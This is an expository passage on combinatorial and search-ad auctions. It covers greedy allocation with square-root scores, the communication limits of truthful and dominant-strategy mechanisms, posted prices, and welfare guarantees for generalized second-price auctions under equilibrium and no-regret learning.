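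Suppose a government sells logging rights to 100 plots of forest. Each of 100 loggers wants a different plot and values it at 1. Two timber companies each want all 100 plots and value the full set at 1. The best allocation gives every logger her plot, for a welfare of 100. The auctioneer accepts the set of compatible bids with the highest total and charges winners their bids, the natural extension of the first-price auction.

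Hartline describes, for any number of items m, a pure Nash equilibrium in which both companies bid 1 and the loggers bid 0. One company wins, and welfare is 1, which is 1/m of the best welfare, here 1%. The other company could win only by paying more than 1. A logger who deviated alone would also have to pay more than 1, for something worth 1 to her. No pure Nash equilibrium of this auction has lower welfare. The auction also has an efficient equilibrium, in which every logger bids 0.01 and ties go to the loggers, but the loggers would have to raise their bids together to reach it from the bad one.

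The auction has low competitive efficiency, which compares revenue with the critical bids. Revenue is 1, while each of the 100 loggers faces a critical bid of 1. The winning company pays for what the other company lost but not for what the loggers lost.

Lehmann and colleagues propose a greedy rule instead. The auctioneer divides each bid by the square root of the number of items in its bundle and ranks the bids by this score, from highest to lowest. She then goes down the list and accepts every bid that shares no items with a bid she has already accepted.

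The square root is a compromise between two bad rankings. If she ranked by the bid alone, a company bidding 1.01 for all 100 plots would beat 100 loggers bidding 1 each. If she ranked by the bid per plot, a logger bidding 1.01 for one plot would beat a company bidding 100 for all of them. Either way she could get about 1% of the best total. With the square root, the company beats loggers bidding 1 each only if it bids more than 10, and a single logger beats a company bidding 100 only if the logger bids more than 10, so in both cases she gets at least about 10%.

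The general proof compares each accepted bid with the bids it blocks. Suppose the rule accepts a bid of b on s items, and this blocks some bids that belong to the best allocation.

1. Each blocked bid has a lower score, so a blocked bid on t items is at most b·√(t/s).
2. There are at most s blocked bids, because each of them needs a different one of the s items.
3. Their bundles do not overlap, so the sizes t add up to at most m. The square roots of at most s such numbers add up to at most √(s·m).
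4. The blocked bids therefore total at most b·√m.

Summing over all accepted bids shows that the rule achieves at least 1/√m of the best possible total. No fast algorithm can guarantee a noticeably larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about NP-hard problems is false.

### The greedy rule with two kinds of payment

The greedy rule is not truthful with VCG payments, even for single-minded bidders. In an example by Lehmann and colleagues, Alice bids 10 for plot A, Bob bids 19 for A and B together, and Carol bids 8 for B. For simplicity they rank by bid per plot, which gives scores of 10, 9.5 and 8, so Alice and Carol win. Without Alice, Bob would have won, and the other bidders' total value would have been 19 instead of 8. VCG would charge Alice the difference, 11, which is more than the plot is worth to her, so she would do better to bid low and lose.

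Charging each winner her critical bid solves the problem. Alice pays 9.5, the bid below which Bob would overtake her. Carol pays nothing, because given Alice's bid, Carol would win with any bid. A winner's price does not depend on her own bid, so she has no reason to misstate her value. She also has no reason to misstate her bundle, since asking for a larger one never lowers the price and a smaller one is useless to her. Truthful bidding is therefore a dominant strategy, and the mechanism guarantees at least 1/√m of the optimal welfare.

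If winners pay their bids instead, the timber companies' equilibrium disappears, because a company that bids 1 for 100 plots has a score of only 0.1. Any logger can beat that score by bidding slightly more than 0.1 for her plot, and once she wins it, neither company can get the full set.

More generally, Hartline shows that the greedy rule has a competitive efficiency of 1/√m. For any set of bids, if every losing bid is raised to just below its critical value, the greedy rule still chooses the same winners, so revenue does not change. The rule also achieves at least 1/√m of the best total for these raised bids, so revenue is at least 1/√m of the best total of critical bids. This argument does not work for the highest-total rule, because raising losing bids can change the winners. The 100 loggers can together displace the company by each bidding slightly more than 0.01, far below their critical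 bids of 1.

Multiplying by the individual efficiency of 1 − 1/e guarantees (1 − 1/e)/√m of the best total at every Bayes-Nash equilibrium, or 6.3% with 100 items. Lucier and Borodin prove a stronger guarantee. If a greedy algorithm achieves 1/c of the best total, every pure Nash equilibrium also achieves 1/c, and the extra loss at Bayes-Nash equilibria shrinks exponentially as c grows. They also cite a bound of 1/(c + 0.58) by Syrgkanis and Tardos. For single-minded bidders and 100 items (c = 10), this guarantees 9.5%, close to the 10% guaranteed by the truthful version.

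Truthful bidding may no longer be optimal once bidders want more than one bundle. Suppose Alice bids 12 for plot A, while Bob values A at 10, B at 10 and the pair at 30. If Bob bids truthfully, he wins the pair, pays 24 and earns 6. If he instead bids 23 for the pair, his score falls to 11.5 per plot, below Alice's 12. Alice then wins A, and Bob gets B for free and earns 10.

Lehmann and colleagues prove that no other payment rule would help. Suppose Alice bids 10 for A, and Bob wants either B alone or the pair. Bob gets the pair when he bids more than 20 for it, and otherwise he gets B. The price of each outcome cannot depend on his bids, or he would bid whatever made it lowest. For honesty to be best, he must be indifferent between the outcomes when the pair is worth exactly 20 to him, whatever he thinks B alone is worth. That is impossible, because his payoff from B rises with its value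 to him while his payoff from the pair stays the same.

When bidders can bid on any number of bundles, the greedy rule still guarantees 1/√(2m) of the optimal welfare. Lucier and Borodin's results imply that the guarantee at equilibrium is almost as good.

### The communication VCG needs

VCG requires every bidder to report 2^m values, and in general no procedure can avoid communication on this scale. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, prove that any exchange of messages that finds the best allocation must also reveal prices that support it. With two bidders, this means a price for each of the 2^m − 1 bundles. The bidders have to rule out every other way of dividing the items, because any of them might be slightly better.

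Researchers therefore ask what is possible with polynomial communication, where the number of bits grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of items, m, and the number of bidders. If bidders answer honestly without any incentive to do so, the best guaranteed share of the optimal welfare is 1/√m for general preferences, 50% for subadditive ones and 63.2% for XOS ones. For submodular preferences, it lies between 63.2% and 81.6%.

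When bidders have gross-substitutes preferences, a class within the submodular one, the best allocation can be found with little communication. A bidder has such preferences if raising the prices of some items never makes her drop an item whose price has not changed, as with a buyer who wants only one camera. The auctioneer can compute VCG payments by finding the best allocation once with all the bidders and once without each of them, so for this class VCG achieves full welfare with little communication.

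For the wider classes, the best deterministic truthful mechanisms keep VCG payments but restrict the allocations. The auctioneer publishes a list of permitted allocations, finds the best one on the list exactly, and charges VCG payments calculated within the list. The mechanism stays truthful because the optimisation is exact. A longer list can contain better allocations but takes more communication to search.

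For subadditive bidders, a simple list of allocations guarantees about 1/√m of the optimal welfare. The list contains every allocation that gives all m items to one bidder and every allocation that gives each bidder at most one item. Call a bundle in the optimal allocation large if it has more than √m items, and small otherwise. There are fewer than √m large bundles. If they make up at least half of the welfare, one of them is worth at least 1/(2√m) of the total, and giving every item to its owner does at least as well. Otherwise the small bundles make up at least half. By subadditivity, each small bundle contains an item worth at least 1/√m of the bundle to its owner, so giving each owner that item also achieves at least 1/(2√m) of the total.

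Qiu and Weinberg (2024), in *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees*, construct better lists. For general preferences, they divide the m items at random into about log m large blocks, repeat this many times, and let each bidder receive any union of blocks from one of the divisions. With 1,000 items and 10 blocks, a single division has only 1,024 unions for a bidder to value. With enough divisions, the few most important items very probably fall into different blocks in at least one, so the auctioneer can allocate those items well. This guarantees a share of about log m/m of the optimal welfare, and a refined version guarantees about √(log m/m) for subadditive bidders. They also prove that no restricted-list mechanism can do much better.

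These shares are much smaller than the 50% that subadditive bidders could reach if they were honest. Many researchers suspect that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee larger shares, but they have proved only small parts of this conjecture.

### Proving that truthfulness costs welfare

*Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-Truthful Combinatorial Auctions* (Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof that truthful mechanisms with polynomial communication sometimes have to do worse than protocols that assume honest bidders. For two bidders with XOS preferences and polynomial communication, honest bidders can secure 75% of the best welfare, while no deterministic truthful mechanism guarantees more than 3/4 − 1/240, or about 74.6%.

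The proof builds on a 2016 result by Shahar Dobzinski. In a truthful mechanism, Bob's values determine a menu for Alice, which lists a price for every bundle she could get. Her report can only affect which bundle she gets from the menu. If it could change the prices, she could lie to get a lower one. Dobzinski showed that for two XOS bidders, any truthful mechanism with polynomial communication can be turned into a one-shot protocol with the same welfare guarantee. In such a protocol, the bidders each send one message at the same time, and the seller then decides.

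In *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction*, Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren (2013) proved that, for bidders who want one item and for subadditive bidders, one-shot protocols need exponentially more communication to reach good allocations than protocols with even a modest amount of back-and-forth. Assadi and colleagues only had to show that no one-shot protocol reaches 75% of the optimal welfare for two XOS bidders.

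This method can't show a gap for three XOS bidders because a one-shot protocol for two XOS bidders secures 23/32 (72%) of the optimal welfare, while even three honest XOS bidders cannot guarantee more than about 70%. In *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions*, Ron, Thomas and colleagues (2024) worked directly with menus and proved a much larger gap for three bidders, each of whom is either subadditive or single-minded. Honest bidders can reach 50%, but a deterministic truthful mechanism cannot guarantee more than 36.6%.

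The number comes from a dilemma in setting a price. Suppose Alice and Bob have subadditive valuations and could together get a welfare of c, while Carol is single-minded and wants a set S. The mechanism has to set Carol's price p from what Alice and Bob have revealed.

- If Carol values S at slightly more than p, she buys it. What remains may be worth almost nothing to Alice and Bob, so welfare may be only p when it could have been c.
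- If she values S at slightly less than p, she doesn't buy. Alice and Bob might have reached c without S, so the best welfare is c + p. But two subadditive bidders can find only half of their best welfare with polynomial communication, so the mechanism may get only c/2.

If x = p/c, the guarantee is at most the smaller of x and 1/(2(1 + x)). The best choice of x makes the two equal, at x = (√3 − 1)/2, or about 0.366. The full proof must ensure that the bidders cannot resolve the uncertainty about S by communicating a little more.

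The gap persists as the number of bidders grows to about log m, but no further. *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025) proves that with many subadditive and single-minded bidders, even honest bidders cannot guarantee more than a third of the optimal welfare, which is less than 36.6%. This is surprising because a single-minded bidder can describe her preferences in full with a short message. She makes the problem harder because the other bidders' bundles must fit around hers, and the bidders can't check this with little communication. For large auctions, nobody has yet proved that deterministic truthful mechanisms must lose a share of the welfare that grows with the number of items, though such proofs exist for a stricter form of truthfulness.

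### When rivals can react to a first message

In all of these results, "truthful" means ex-post truthful, so honesty is an ex-post equilibrium. This is weaker than DSIC when a mechanism has several rounds. *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak, 2022) gives the example of a second-price auction in which bidders announce their bids one after another. Alice values the item at 10 and bids first. Bob plans to bid 9 if she bids 10, and 0 if she bids anything else. An honest bid earns Alice 1, while a bid of 11 earns her 10 because she pays nothing. The auction is therefore not DSIC, but it is ex-post truthful because honesty would be best if Bob announced his value. Bob loses nothing by following his plan if his value is below 10, because Alice would outbid him anyway.

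The same threat can arise in any mechanism where Bob hears from Alice before he has finished speaking. If she can open with message X or Y, Bob can continue in a way that helps her after X and hurts her after Y. Alice might then send X when she is supposed to send Y. A DSIC mechanism can avoid this only if Y guarantees her a good result whatever Bob does, or if Bob has to commit before he hears her message. Both remedies limit what later rounds can achieve, so a DSIC mechanism works almost like a one-shot protocol.

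The revelation principle still turns any ex-post truthful mechanism into a DSIC one by making everybody report all their values at once, but with bundles that report can be exponentially longer than the original mechanism's communication. Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2020) proved in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* that this exponential increase is sometimes unavoidable. They constructed two artificial problems. One takes exponentially more communication to solve with an ex-post truthful mechanism than with honest participants, and the other takes exponentially more with a DSIC mechanism than with an ex-post truthful one.

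Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak found the same blow-up in communication in ordinary auctions. For two bidders with gross-substitutes valuations, VCG can reach full welfare with polynomial communication if truthfulness only has to hold ex post, but a DSIC mechanism needs exponential communication. For general valuations and many bidders, they proved that no deterministic DSIC mechanism with polynomial communication can guarantee much more than a 1/m share of the optimal welfare.

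The welfare lost by not reaching the exact optimum might still be small. When the items are identical and each extra unit is worth less to a bidder than the one before, exact DSIC mechanisms also need far more communication than ex-post truthful ones, but a DSIC mechanism that uses little communication can get arbitrarily close to the optimal welfare. Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak left open whether such a mechanism exists for gross substitutes.

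Qiu (2026), in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, proves that it is not. With polynomial communication, the share that a deterministic DSIC mechanism can guarantee is at most, up to a constant factor,

- (log m/m)^(1/7) for gross-substitutes preferences,
- (log m/m)^(1/5) for XOS preferences,
- log m/m for general preferences.

The last bound is tight, because Qiu and Weinberg's mechanism for general preferences is DSIC and achieves it. The bound for gross substitutes approaches zero, but slowly, since m/log m must grow 128-fold to halve it. Ex-post truthful VCG achieves 100% of the optimal welfare on the same auctions. The bounds apply to mechanisms in which honest bidders never lose money and the seller never pays bidders.

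The proof turns a good DSIC mechanism into a one-shot protocol that cannot exist.

1. Take an auction with groups of bidders in which each bidder has an exponentially long list of bundles she likes. Each group hides one special bidder with a special bundle. The special bundles fit together, while any two other bundles overlap. Almost all the welfare comes from the special bundles, and a short message cannot describe a whole list.
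2. Suppose a DSIC mechanism does well on such auctions. By the argument about reactions, a bidder's first message must already guarantee her a good payoff in most cases, whatever the others do afterwards.
3. The seller can then collect only the first messages, check which bidders they guarantee a good payoff, and serve those bidders. This is a one-shot protocol that finds the special bundles, which is impossible with short messages.

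Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak had used this plan for bidders with all-or-nothing values, where any positive payoff shows that the bidder got her full value. But an XOS or gross-substitutes bidder can earn a little from a small part of what she wants. Qiu deals with this by doubling a few randomly chosen values on each list. A short first message rarely reveals whether the special bundle is among them, so the mechanism has to treat the bidder as if it might be and guarantee her a large payoff.

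How much these results matter depends on how seriously a seller should take threats like Bob's. Bob gains nothing from his plan, so a bidder who cares only about her own payoff has no particular reason to carry out one like it. Rivals who meet often or want to weaken each other may have a reason. The model of Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak also assumes that every bidder sees every message. They leave open how much private channels to a trusted auctioneer would help in general.

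### Posted prices and random choices

Randomised mechanisms can do much better. A universally truthful mechanism is a random choice among DSIC mechanisms, so honesty is still best for bidders who know how every coin flip came out. For general preferences, one such mechanism secures about 1/√m of the best welfare, which is as much as any mechanism can guarantee even when bidders are honest. Together with the bound of about 1/m for deterministic DSIC mechanisms, this gave the first proof that randomness helps truthful mechanisms.

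Most of the good randomised mechanisms for bidders without complements use posted prices. The seller sets a price for each item, buyers arrive one at a time, and each takes her favourite bundle from what is left. Buyers cannot influence the prices they face, so each should buy what she wants most. The hard part is choosing prices without knowing the buyers' values. The table lists the progress that Rubinstein and Singla (2026) record in *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* for mechanisms that know nothing about the distribution of values. The last row is their own result for XOS buyers. The right-hand column gives each formula's value for a million items, with base-2 logarithms and no constant factors, so its numbers compare the formulas but are not guarantees.

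| Year | Share of the best welfare | Formula with a million items |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 (deterministic) | 1/√m | 0.1% |
| 2006 | 1/log² m | 0.3% |
| 2007 | 1/(log m · log log m) | 1.2% |
| 2012 | 1/log m | 5% |
| 2016 | 1/√(log m) | 22% |
| 2019 | 1/(log log m)³ | 1.2% |
| 2021 | 1/(log log m)² | 5% |
| 2026 | 1/log log m | 23% |

The 2019 formula gives a better guarantee than the 2016 one only when the number of items, m, exceeds about 2 to the power of 600 million, so it was a theoretical advance. The 2026 formula does so above about 65,000 items. Nobody knows whether a truthful mechanism can guarantee a constant share of the optimal welfare.

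The seller can do much better if she knows something about the buyers. Michal Feldman, Nick Gravin and Brendan Lucier showed in 2015 that when buyers have independent XOS preferences drawn from known distributions, fixed item prices guarantee at least half of the optimal expected welfare. To see why in the case of one item, suppose the seller sets a price p at which the item sells with probability one half. Her expected revenue is p/2. Each buyer finds the item still available with probability at least one half, and if her value exceeds p, she then buys it and gains the difference. The buyers' total expected gain is therefore at least half the expected value of (highest value − p). Adding the revenue gives at least half of the expected highest value.

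No seller who meets buyers in a fixed order can guarantee more, even if the buyers are honest. Suppose again that Alice values the item at 100 with probability 1% and at 0 otherwise, and Bob always values it at 1, so the best allocation averages 1.99. If Bob arrives first, welfare averages 1 whether the seller sells to him or waits for Alice.

Feldman, Gravin and Lucier set each price at half of the item's expected contribution to the maximum welfare. A seller with limited data can't estimate this reliably, because rare buyers with huge values may account for most of it. A price at which the item sells half the time is easier to find. Paul Dütting and four co-authors proved in 2024 that prices exist at which every item sells with probability about one half, and that the seller can learn them from a number of past samples that grows polynomially with m.

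Rubinstein and Singla cut this to about log log m samples of each buyer's preferences and still guarantee a share as close to half as the seller likes. The prices in the 2024 proof are a Nash equilibrium of an imaginary game in which each item has a player who raises its price if it sells too often and lowers it if it sells too rarely. Randomised prices close to a correlated equilibrium of this game suffice for the welfare proof, and simple learning procedures find them quickly. A single sample guarantees a share of about 1/log log m.

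With two bidders, giving all the items to one of them at random already guarantees half of the optimal welfare. Qiu gives a universally DSIC mechanism that guarantees 61.8% for two submodular bidders. It gives away a random part of the items and sells the rest in parallel second-price auctions, where the bidder who reports the higher value for an item may buy it at the other's reported value. When values are nearly additive, these prices lead the right bidder to buy. When they are far from additive, bidders may leave many items unsold, but then a random split does better than half. Qiu also proves that a mechanism of this kind needs exponential communication to reach 99.99%, even for two bidders from a narrow subclass of gross substitutes.

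### Truthful mechanisms beside item auctions

The table compares what is known with polynomial communication. Entries without a percentage hold up to a constant factor.

| Preferences | Honest bidders | Best known deterministic truthful | Limit for deterministic DSIC | Best known universally truthful | First-price item auctions in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross substitutes | 100% | 100% (ex-post) | (log m/m)^(1/7) | 100% (ex-post) | at least 63.2% |
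| Submodular | 63.2% to 81.6% | √(log m/m) | (log m/m)^(1/7) | 1/log log m | 63.2% |
| XOS | 63.2% | √(log m/m) | (log m/m)^(1/5) | 1/log log m | 63.2% |
| Subadditive | 50% | √(log m/m) | (log m/m)^(1/5) | a power of 1/log log m | 50% |
| General | 1/√m | log m/m | log m/m | 1/√m | approaches 0 |

For submodular, XOS and subadditive bidders, the item auctions appear to have far better welfare guarantees than any truthful mechanism, but the guarantees rest on different assumptions. A truthful mechanism guarantees its share of the optimal welfare for every possible set of values, and bidders need to know nothing about each other. The guarantees for item auctions assume that values are independent, that bidders know the distributions, and that they play an equilibrium, which may be too hard to compute.

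Posted prices with samples can be compared more closely with item auctions, because both guarantees then assume independent values from stable distributions. For XOS bidders, posted prices guarantee 50% of the optimal welfare and first-price item auctions guarantee 63.2%. The seller needs the data in a posted-price sale, while the bidders need it in an item auction. A seller who has run similar sales before may well prefer posted prices, even though their worst-case guarantee is 13 percentage points lower. With no data, she chooses between a truthful mechanism whose guarantee shrinks as the sale grows and one with a constant guarantee that depends on the bidders' skill.

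### Advised strategies

Posted prices are truthful only if each bidder picks their favourite bundle, and finding that bundle is NP-hard for submodular preferences. When both the mechanism and the bidders must compute quickly, no truthful mechanism can guarantee submodular bidders noticeably more than a 1/√m share of the optimal welfare, although fast algorithms reach 63.2% when bidders are honest.

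*Implementation in Advised Strategies* (Cai, Thomas and Weinberg, 2020) avoids this limit by relaxing truthfulness slightly. The designer gives each bidder an advice program. The bidder enters the strategy she has in mind, and the program returns either the same strategy or one that dominates it. The welfare guarantee has to hold whenever no bidder plays a strategy that the program would replace.

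The simplest example has one buyer, who may take any k of the m items for free. Finding the best k items is NP-hard, and no fast truthful mechanism can guarantee much more than 1/√m of the best value. But a known fast algorithm finds a set worth at least 63.2% of the best one. The program compares this set with the buyer's own choice and recommends the better of the two. The buyer may find a better set herself, and she gets at least 63.2% of the best value unless she ignores an improvement that she could easily check.

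Posted prices need a more careful approach, because even finding a bundle that gives a buyer a reasonable fraction of the best possible payoff is NP-hard. Cai and colleagues advise buyers using a procedure that finds a bundle whose payoff is at least half of the best payoff the buyer could get if all prices doubled. With this advice, a posted-price mechanism from 2019 keeps its guarantee of about 1/(log log m)³ for submodular buyers and runs in polynomial time.

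The assumption about behaviour is weaker than dominance, since every bidder who plays a dominant strategy follows the advice, and so do some who play dominated strategies. Like dominance, it requires no beliefs about rivals and no equilibrium. But bidders must use the program or do at least as well without it, which seems reasonable for companies that bid with software and less so for people who bid by hand.

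Some guarantees for item auctions apply to equilibria that bidders learn over many rounds, which requires them to find their favourite bundle at the current prices each time. Cai and colleagues point out that the same shortcut, settling for an approximately favourite bundle, lets submodular bidders learn such equilibria in polynomial time.

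## Auctions for advertising positions

VCG is impractical for large combinatorial auctions because bidders would have to report too much and the best allocation is too hard to find. Neither problem arises when a search engine sells the advertising positions on a page of results, because each advertiser reports only her value for a click, and sorting these values gives the best allocation. Yet search engines built their business on the generalized second-price (GSP) auction, in which truthful bidding is not a dominant strategy. Since VCG would be practical here, any welfare that GSP loses results from the choice of format.

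### How the auction works

A page has several slots for ads, and users click more often on ads in higher slots. Each advertiser bids an amount per click. The highest bidder gets the top slot, the second-highest gets the next one, and so on. Each advertiser pays the next-highest bid for every click. With only one slot, this is the second-price auction.

Suppose the top slot brings 1 click a minute and the second slot 0.9, and Alice, Bob and Carol value a click at 10, 4 and 2. If all three bid honestly, Alice gets the top slot, pays 4 per click and earns 6 a minute. If she bids 3 instead, she gets the second slot, pays 2 per click and earns 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 a minute. Honest bidding is therefore not an equilibrium. Unlike in an auction of one item, Alice's bid decides which slot she gets as well as whether she wins, and the lower slot can earn her more.

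VCG would charge Alice the loss she imposes on the others. Without her, Bob would get 1 click and Carol 0.9, worth 5.8 to them in total. With her, Bob gets 0.9 clicks and Carol none, worth 3.6. Alice therefore pays 2.2 and earns 7.8. Bob pays 1.8, the value to Carol of the 0.9 clicks she loses because of him.

Real search auctions also use a quality factor, the search engine's estimate of how likely users are to click each ad. The search engine ranks ads by bid times quality and charges each advertiser the lowest bid that would have kept her slot. An ad with a 10% click rate and a $1 bid outranks one with a 2% click rate and a $3 bid, and its owner pays $0.60 per click. Yahoo once ranked ads by bid alone. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2012), in *Bounding the inefficiency of outcomes in generalized second price auctions*, point out that the resulting welfare loss can grow in proportion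 to the range of quality factors. The examples below give all ads the same quality.

### Envy-free equilibria

In 2007, Benjamin Edelman, Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz, and separately Hal Varian, analysed GSP assuming that advertisers know each other's values. They proved that it always has an equilibrium with the same allocation and payments as VCG. In the example, Alice bids 10, Bob 2.2 and Carol 2. Alice pays 2.2 for the top slot, and Bob pays 2 per click for the second, or 1.8 in total. No one gains by changing their bid, because Alice would earn only 7.2 in the second slot, Bob would have to pay 10 per click for the top one, and Carol would have to pay 2.2 per click for clicks worth 2 each to her.

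This equilibrium is envy-free, which means that no advertiser would rather have another's slot at the price the other pays for it. Every envy-free equilibrium is efficient. Suppose an advertiser with value v holds a slot with more clicks than the slot of an advertiser with value w. The extra clicks are worth at least their extra cost to the first advertiser and at most that cost to the second, so v is at least w.

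In the example, Bob can bid anything from 2.2 to 2.8 without creating envy. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz showed that the equilibrium with VCG payments gives the search engine the lowest revenue of all envy-free equilibria, which is one reason a seller might prefer GSP to VCG.

Nash equilibria need not be envy-free. Suppose Bob bids 4, Alice 2.1 and Carol 2. Bob gets the top slot and earns 1.9, more than the 1.8 he would earn in the second slot. Alice gets the second slot and earns 7.2. She envies Bob, who pays 2.1 for the top slot, but she would have to pay his bid of 4 to take it and would then earn 6. Nobody gains by deviating, and welfare is 13 out of a possible 13.6, or 96%.

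The economists' informal argument against such equilibria is that Alice can force Bob out of the top slot. If she raises her bid to 3.9, she still pays 2 per click, but Bob's profit falls to 0.1 and he would do better in the second slot. This is risky for Alice because Bob could respond by bidding 3.8, which gives him the second slot and leaves her paying 3.8 for the top one. She would then earn 6.2, less than before. Caragiannis and colleagues note that nobody had justified selecting envy-free equilibria with a formal game-theoretic analysis, so they set out to bound the welfare loss at every equilibrium instead.

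### The worst pure equilibrium

Some restriction on overbidding is necessary because GSP with one slot has the same bad equilibria as the second-price auction. Caragiannis and colleagues assume that nobody bids above her value per click. As in the second-price auction, bidding one's value weakly dominates any higher bid, although lower bids may be better.

With two bidders and two slots, the worst pure Nash equilibrium achieves exactly 80% of the best welfare. Suppose the slots bring 1 and 0.5 clicks, and Alice and Bob value a click at 1 and 0.5. Bob bids 0.5 and Alice bids 0. Alice gets the second slot for free and earns 0.5, the same as she would earn by paying 0.5 for the top slot. Welfare is 1, while the best possible is 1.25.

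A short argument shows that the loss can never exceed half. Take an advertiser with value v in a slot that brings a clicks. Suppose her slot in the best allocation brings A clicks and an advertiser with value w now holds it. She could take that slot by paying the holder's bid, which is at most w. Since she prefers not to,

a·v ≥ A·(v − w), or a·v + A·w ≥ A·v.

The inequality also holds if her current slot is at least as good. Summed over all advertisers, each of the two terms on the left equals equilibrium welfare, the second because it counts each slot once with its current holder. The right side sums to the best possible welfare, so equilibrium welfare is at least half of that. Dividing the inequality by A·v shows that two advertisers can be in the wrong order only if their slots bring similar numbers of clicks or their values are similar, which is why equilibria cannot be very bad.

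Caragiannis and colleagues raise the guarantee to 78.0% of the optimal welfare, for any number of slots and bidders, by following these misplacements from slot to slot. Their worst example, with three bidders and three slots, achieves 79.4%, so the guarantee cannot be raised much further.

### Semi-smoothness

Known values are a strong assumption for search advertising. The user, place and time vary from query to query, so an advertiser may not know who else is competing, and she bids without seeing the quality factors that the search engine computes. These uncertainties are correlated across advertisers. For example, when a bot makes the search, no ad will get a genuine click. Gomes and Sweeney showed that GSP may have no efficient equilibrium when values are uncertain.

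The smoothness proof for the first-price auction does not carry over directly to GSP. That proof subtracts revenue, which is part of welfare, from what bidders could gain by deviating. In GSP, an advertiser can bid high enough to keep others out of a slot and still pay almost nothing, as Bob does in the 80% example. A proof for GSP must therefore subtract the bids themselves, which are at most the bidders' values if no one overbids.

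Caragiannis and colleagues call a game (λ, μ)-semi-smooth if each player has a deviation that depends only on her own value, and the payoffs from these deviations, each made alone, always add up to at least

λ · (best welfare) − μ · (current welfare).

Tim Roughgarden's original definition of smoothness for games required a similar inequality to hold for every possible set of deviations, a condition GSP does not satisfy. Semi-smoothness requires the inequality for only one set. In equilibrium, each player's payoff is at least what their deviation would bring, and welfare is at least the sum of the payoffs, so equilibrium welfare is at least λ/(1 + μ) of the maximum.

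In GSP, an advertiser with value v can deviate by bidding v/2. Again let A be the number of clicks in the slot she gets in the best allocation, and let w be the value of that slot's current holder.

- If the new bid wins her that slot or a better one, she pays at most v/2 per click and earns at least A·v/2.
- If it does not, the holder must be bidding at least v/2, so w is at least v/2 and A·v/2 − A·w is at most 0. Her payoff is never negative.

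In both cases she earns at least A·v/2 − A·w. Summing this bound over all advertisers shows that GSP is (½, 1)-semi-smooth, which guarantees at least 25% of the best welfare. Replacing v/2 with the random bid from the first-price proof improves λ to 1 − 1/e and the guarantee to 31.6%. *Improved Social Welfare Bounds for GSP at Equilibrium* (Lucier and Paes Leme, 2010) had proved the 31.6% guarantee for independent values, up from an earlier 12.5%. A more careful analysis by Caragiannis and colleagues raises the guarantee to 34.2%.

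As in the first-price auction, the deviation depends only on the advertiser's own value, so the guarantee holds under any correlation among values and quality factors, and even when some advertisers know more about the market than others. Lucier and Paes Leme show that if some bidders are irrational but do not overbid, total welfare is still at least 31.6% of the best welfare the rational bidders could have had among themselves.

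### What learning bidders reach

Search auctions for the same keyword run over and over, and advertisers keep adjusting their bids. Nothing ensures that the bids settle down, but as in simultaneous auctions, the welfare guarantees need only that each advertiser has little regret. Her average regret over T rounds for not having always bid b′ is

(1/T) · Σ [her payoff in round t from bidding b′ − her actual payoff in round t],

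where the sum runs over the T rounds and the others' bids stay as they were. She has vanishing regret if, as T grows, the largest such average over all b′ approaches zero or falls below it.

Vanishing regret leads to coarse correlated equilibrium almost by definition:

1. Pick one of the T rounds at random, each with probability 1/T, and consider the bids that everyone made in that round. This gives a joint distribution of bids, usually a correlated one because the bidders were reacting to the same history.
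2. An advertiser's expected payoff under this distribution is her average payoff over the T rounds. What she would expect from always bidding b′ is likewise her average payoff from b′.
3. If her regret is at most ε, no fixed bid would raise her expected payoff by more than ε. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium up to an error of ε, and the error disappears as T grows.

Semi-smoothness also gives the guarantee directly, without passing through an equilibrium. With n advertisers whose regret is at most ε, average welfare is at least

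(λ · best welfare − n·ε)/(1 + μ).

The bound holds even if the bids cycle forever. For the 25% guarantee, advertisers need only avoid regret for not having bid half their value, rather than for every possible bid. Roughgarden and colleagues call such results extension theorems because they extend a guarantee proved for fixed bids and known values to learning and to private information.

No regret is more realistic here than in simultaneous auctions of many items, because a GSP bidder chooses a single number. If she can bid any whole number of cents up to $10, her learning algorithm needs only about 1,000 scores, one for each bid. The standard algorithm raises each bid's score according to what that bid would have earned, and chooses bids with higher scores more often. After 10,000 auctions, its average regret is at most about 2% of the largest possible payoff. Algorithms that learn more slowly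 work even if she sees only whether users clicked her ad and what the click cost.

When values and quality factors stay fixed, the guarantee for learning bidders rises from 34.2% to 43.3%. Caragiannis and colleagues prove this with two ideas. First, every bid except the highest sets the price of the slot above it, so revenue covers these bids and the proof doesn't have to subtract them from welfare. Second, the advertiser who belongs in the top slot can safely deviate to her full value, because there is no higher slot that she could win at too high a price. If everyone else deviates to half their value, these ideas give a guarantee of only one third, so the proof uses random bids instead.

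The table collects the guarantees for bidders who never bid above their value.

| Setting | Price of anarchy as a number above 1 | Guaranteed share of the best welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Nash equilibrium, known values | 1.282 (worst example 1.259) | 78.0% (worst example 79.4%) |
| Mixed Nash, coarse correlated or no regret, known values | at most 2.310 | 43.3% |
| Bayes-Nash or no regret, uncertain values and quality | at most 2.927 | 34.2% |

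### Is 43.3% the true worst case?

For years nobody knew whether welfare with learning bidders could fall as low as 43.3% of the optimum. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis, September 2026) proved that it can if no-overbidding has to hold only on average, so that an advertiser's bid times her clicks may exceed her value for those clicks in some rounds. The exact figure is 1 − w, where w ≈ 0.567 solves w·e^w = 1.

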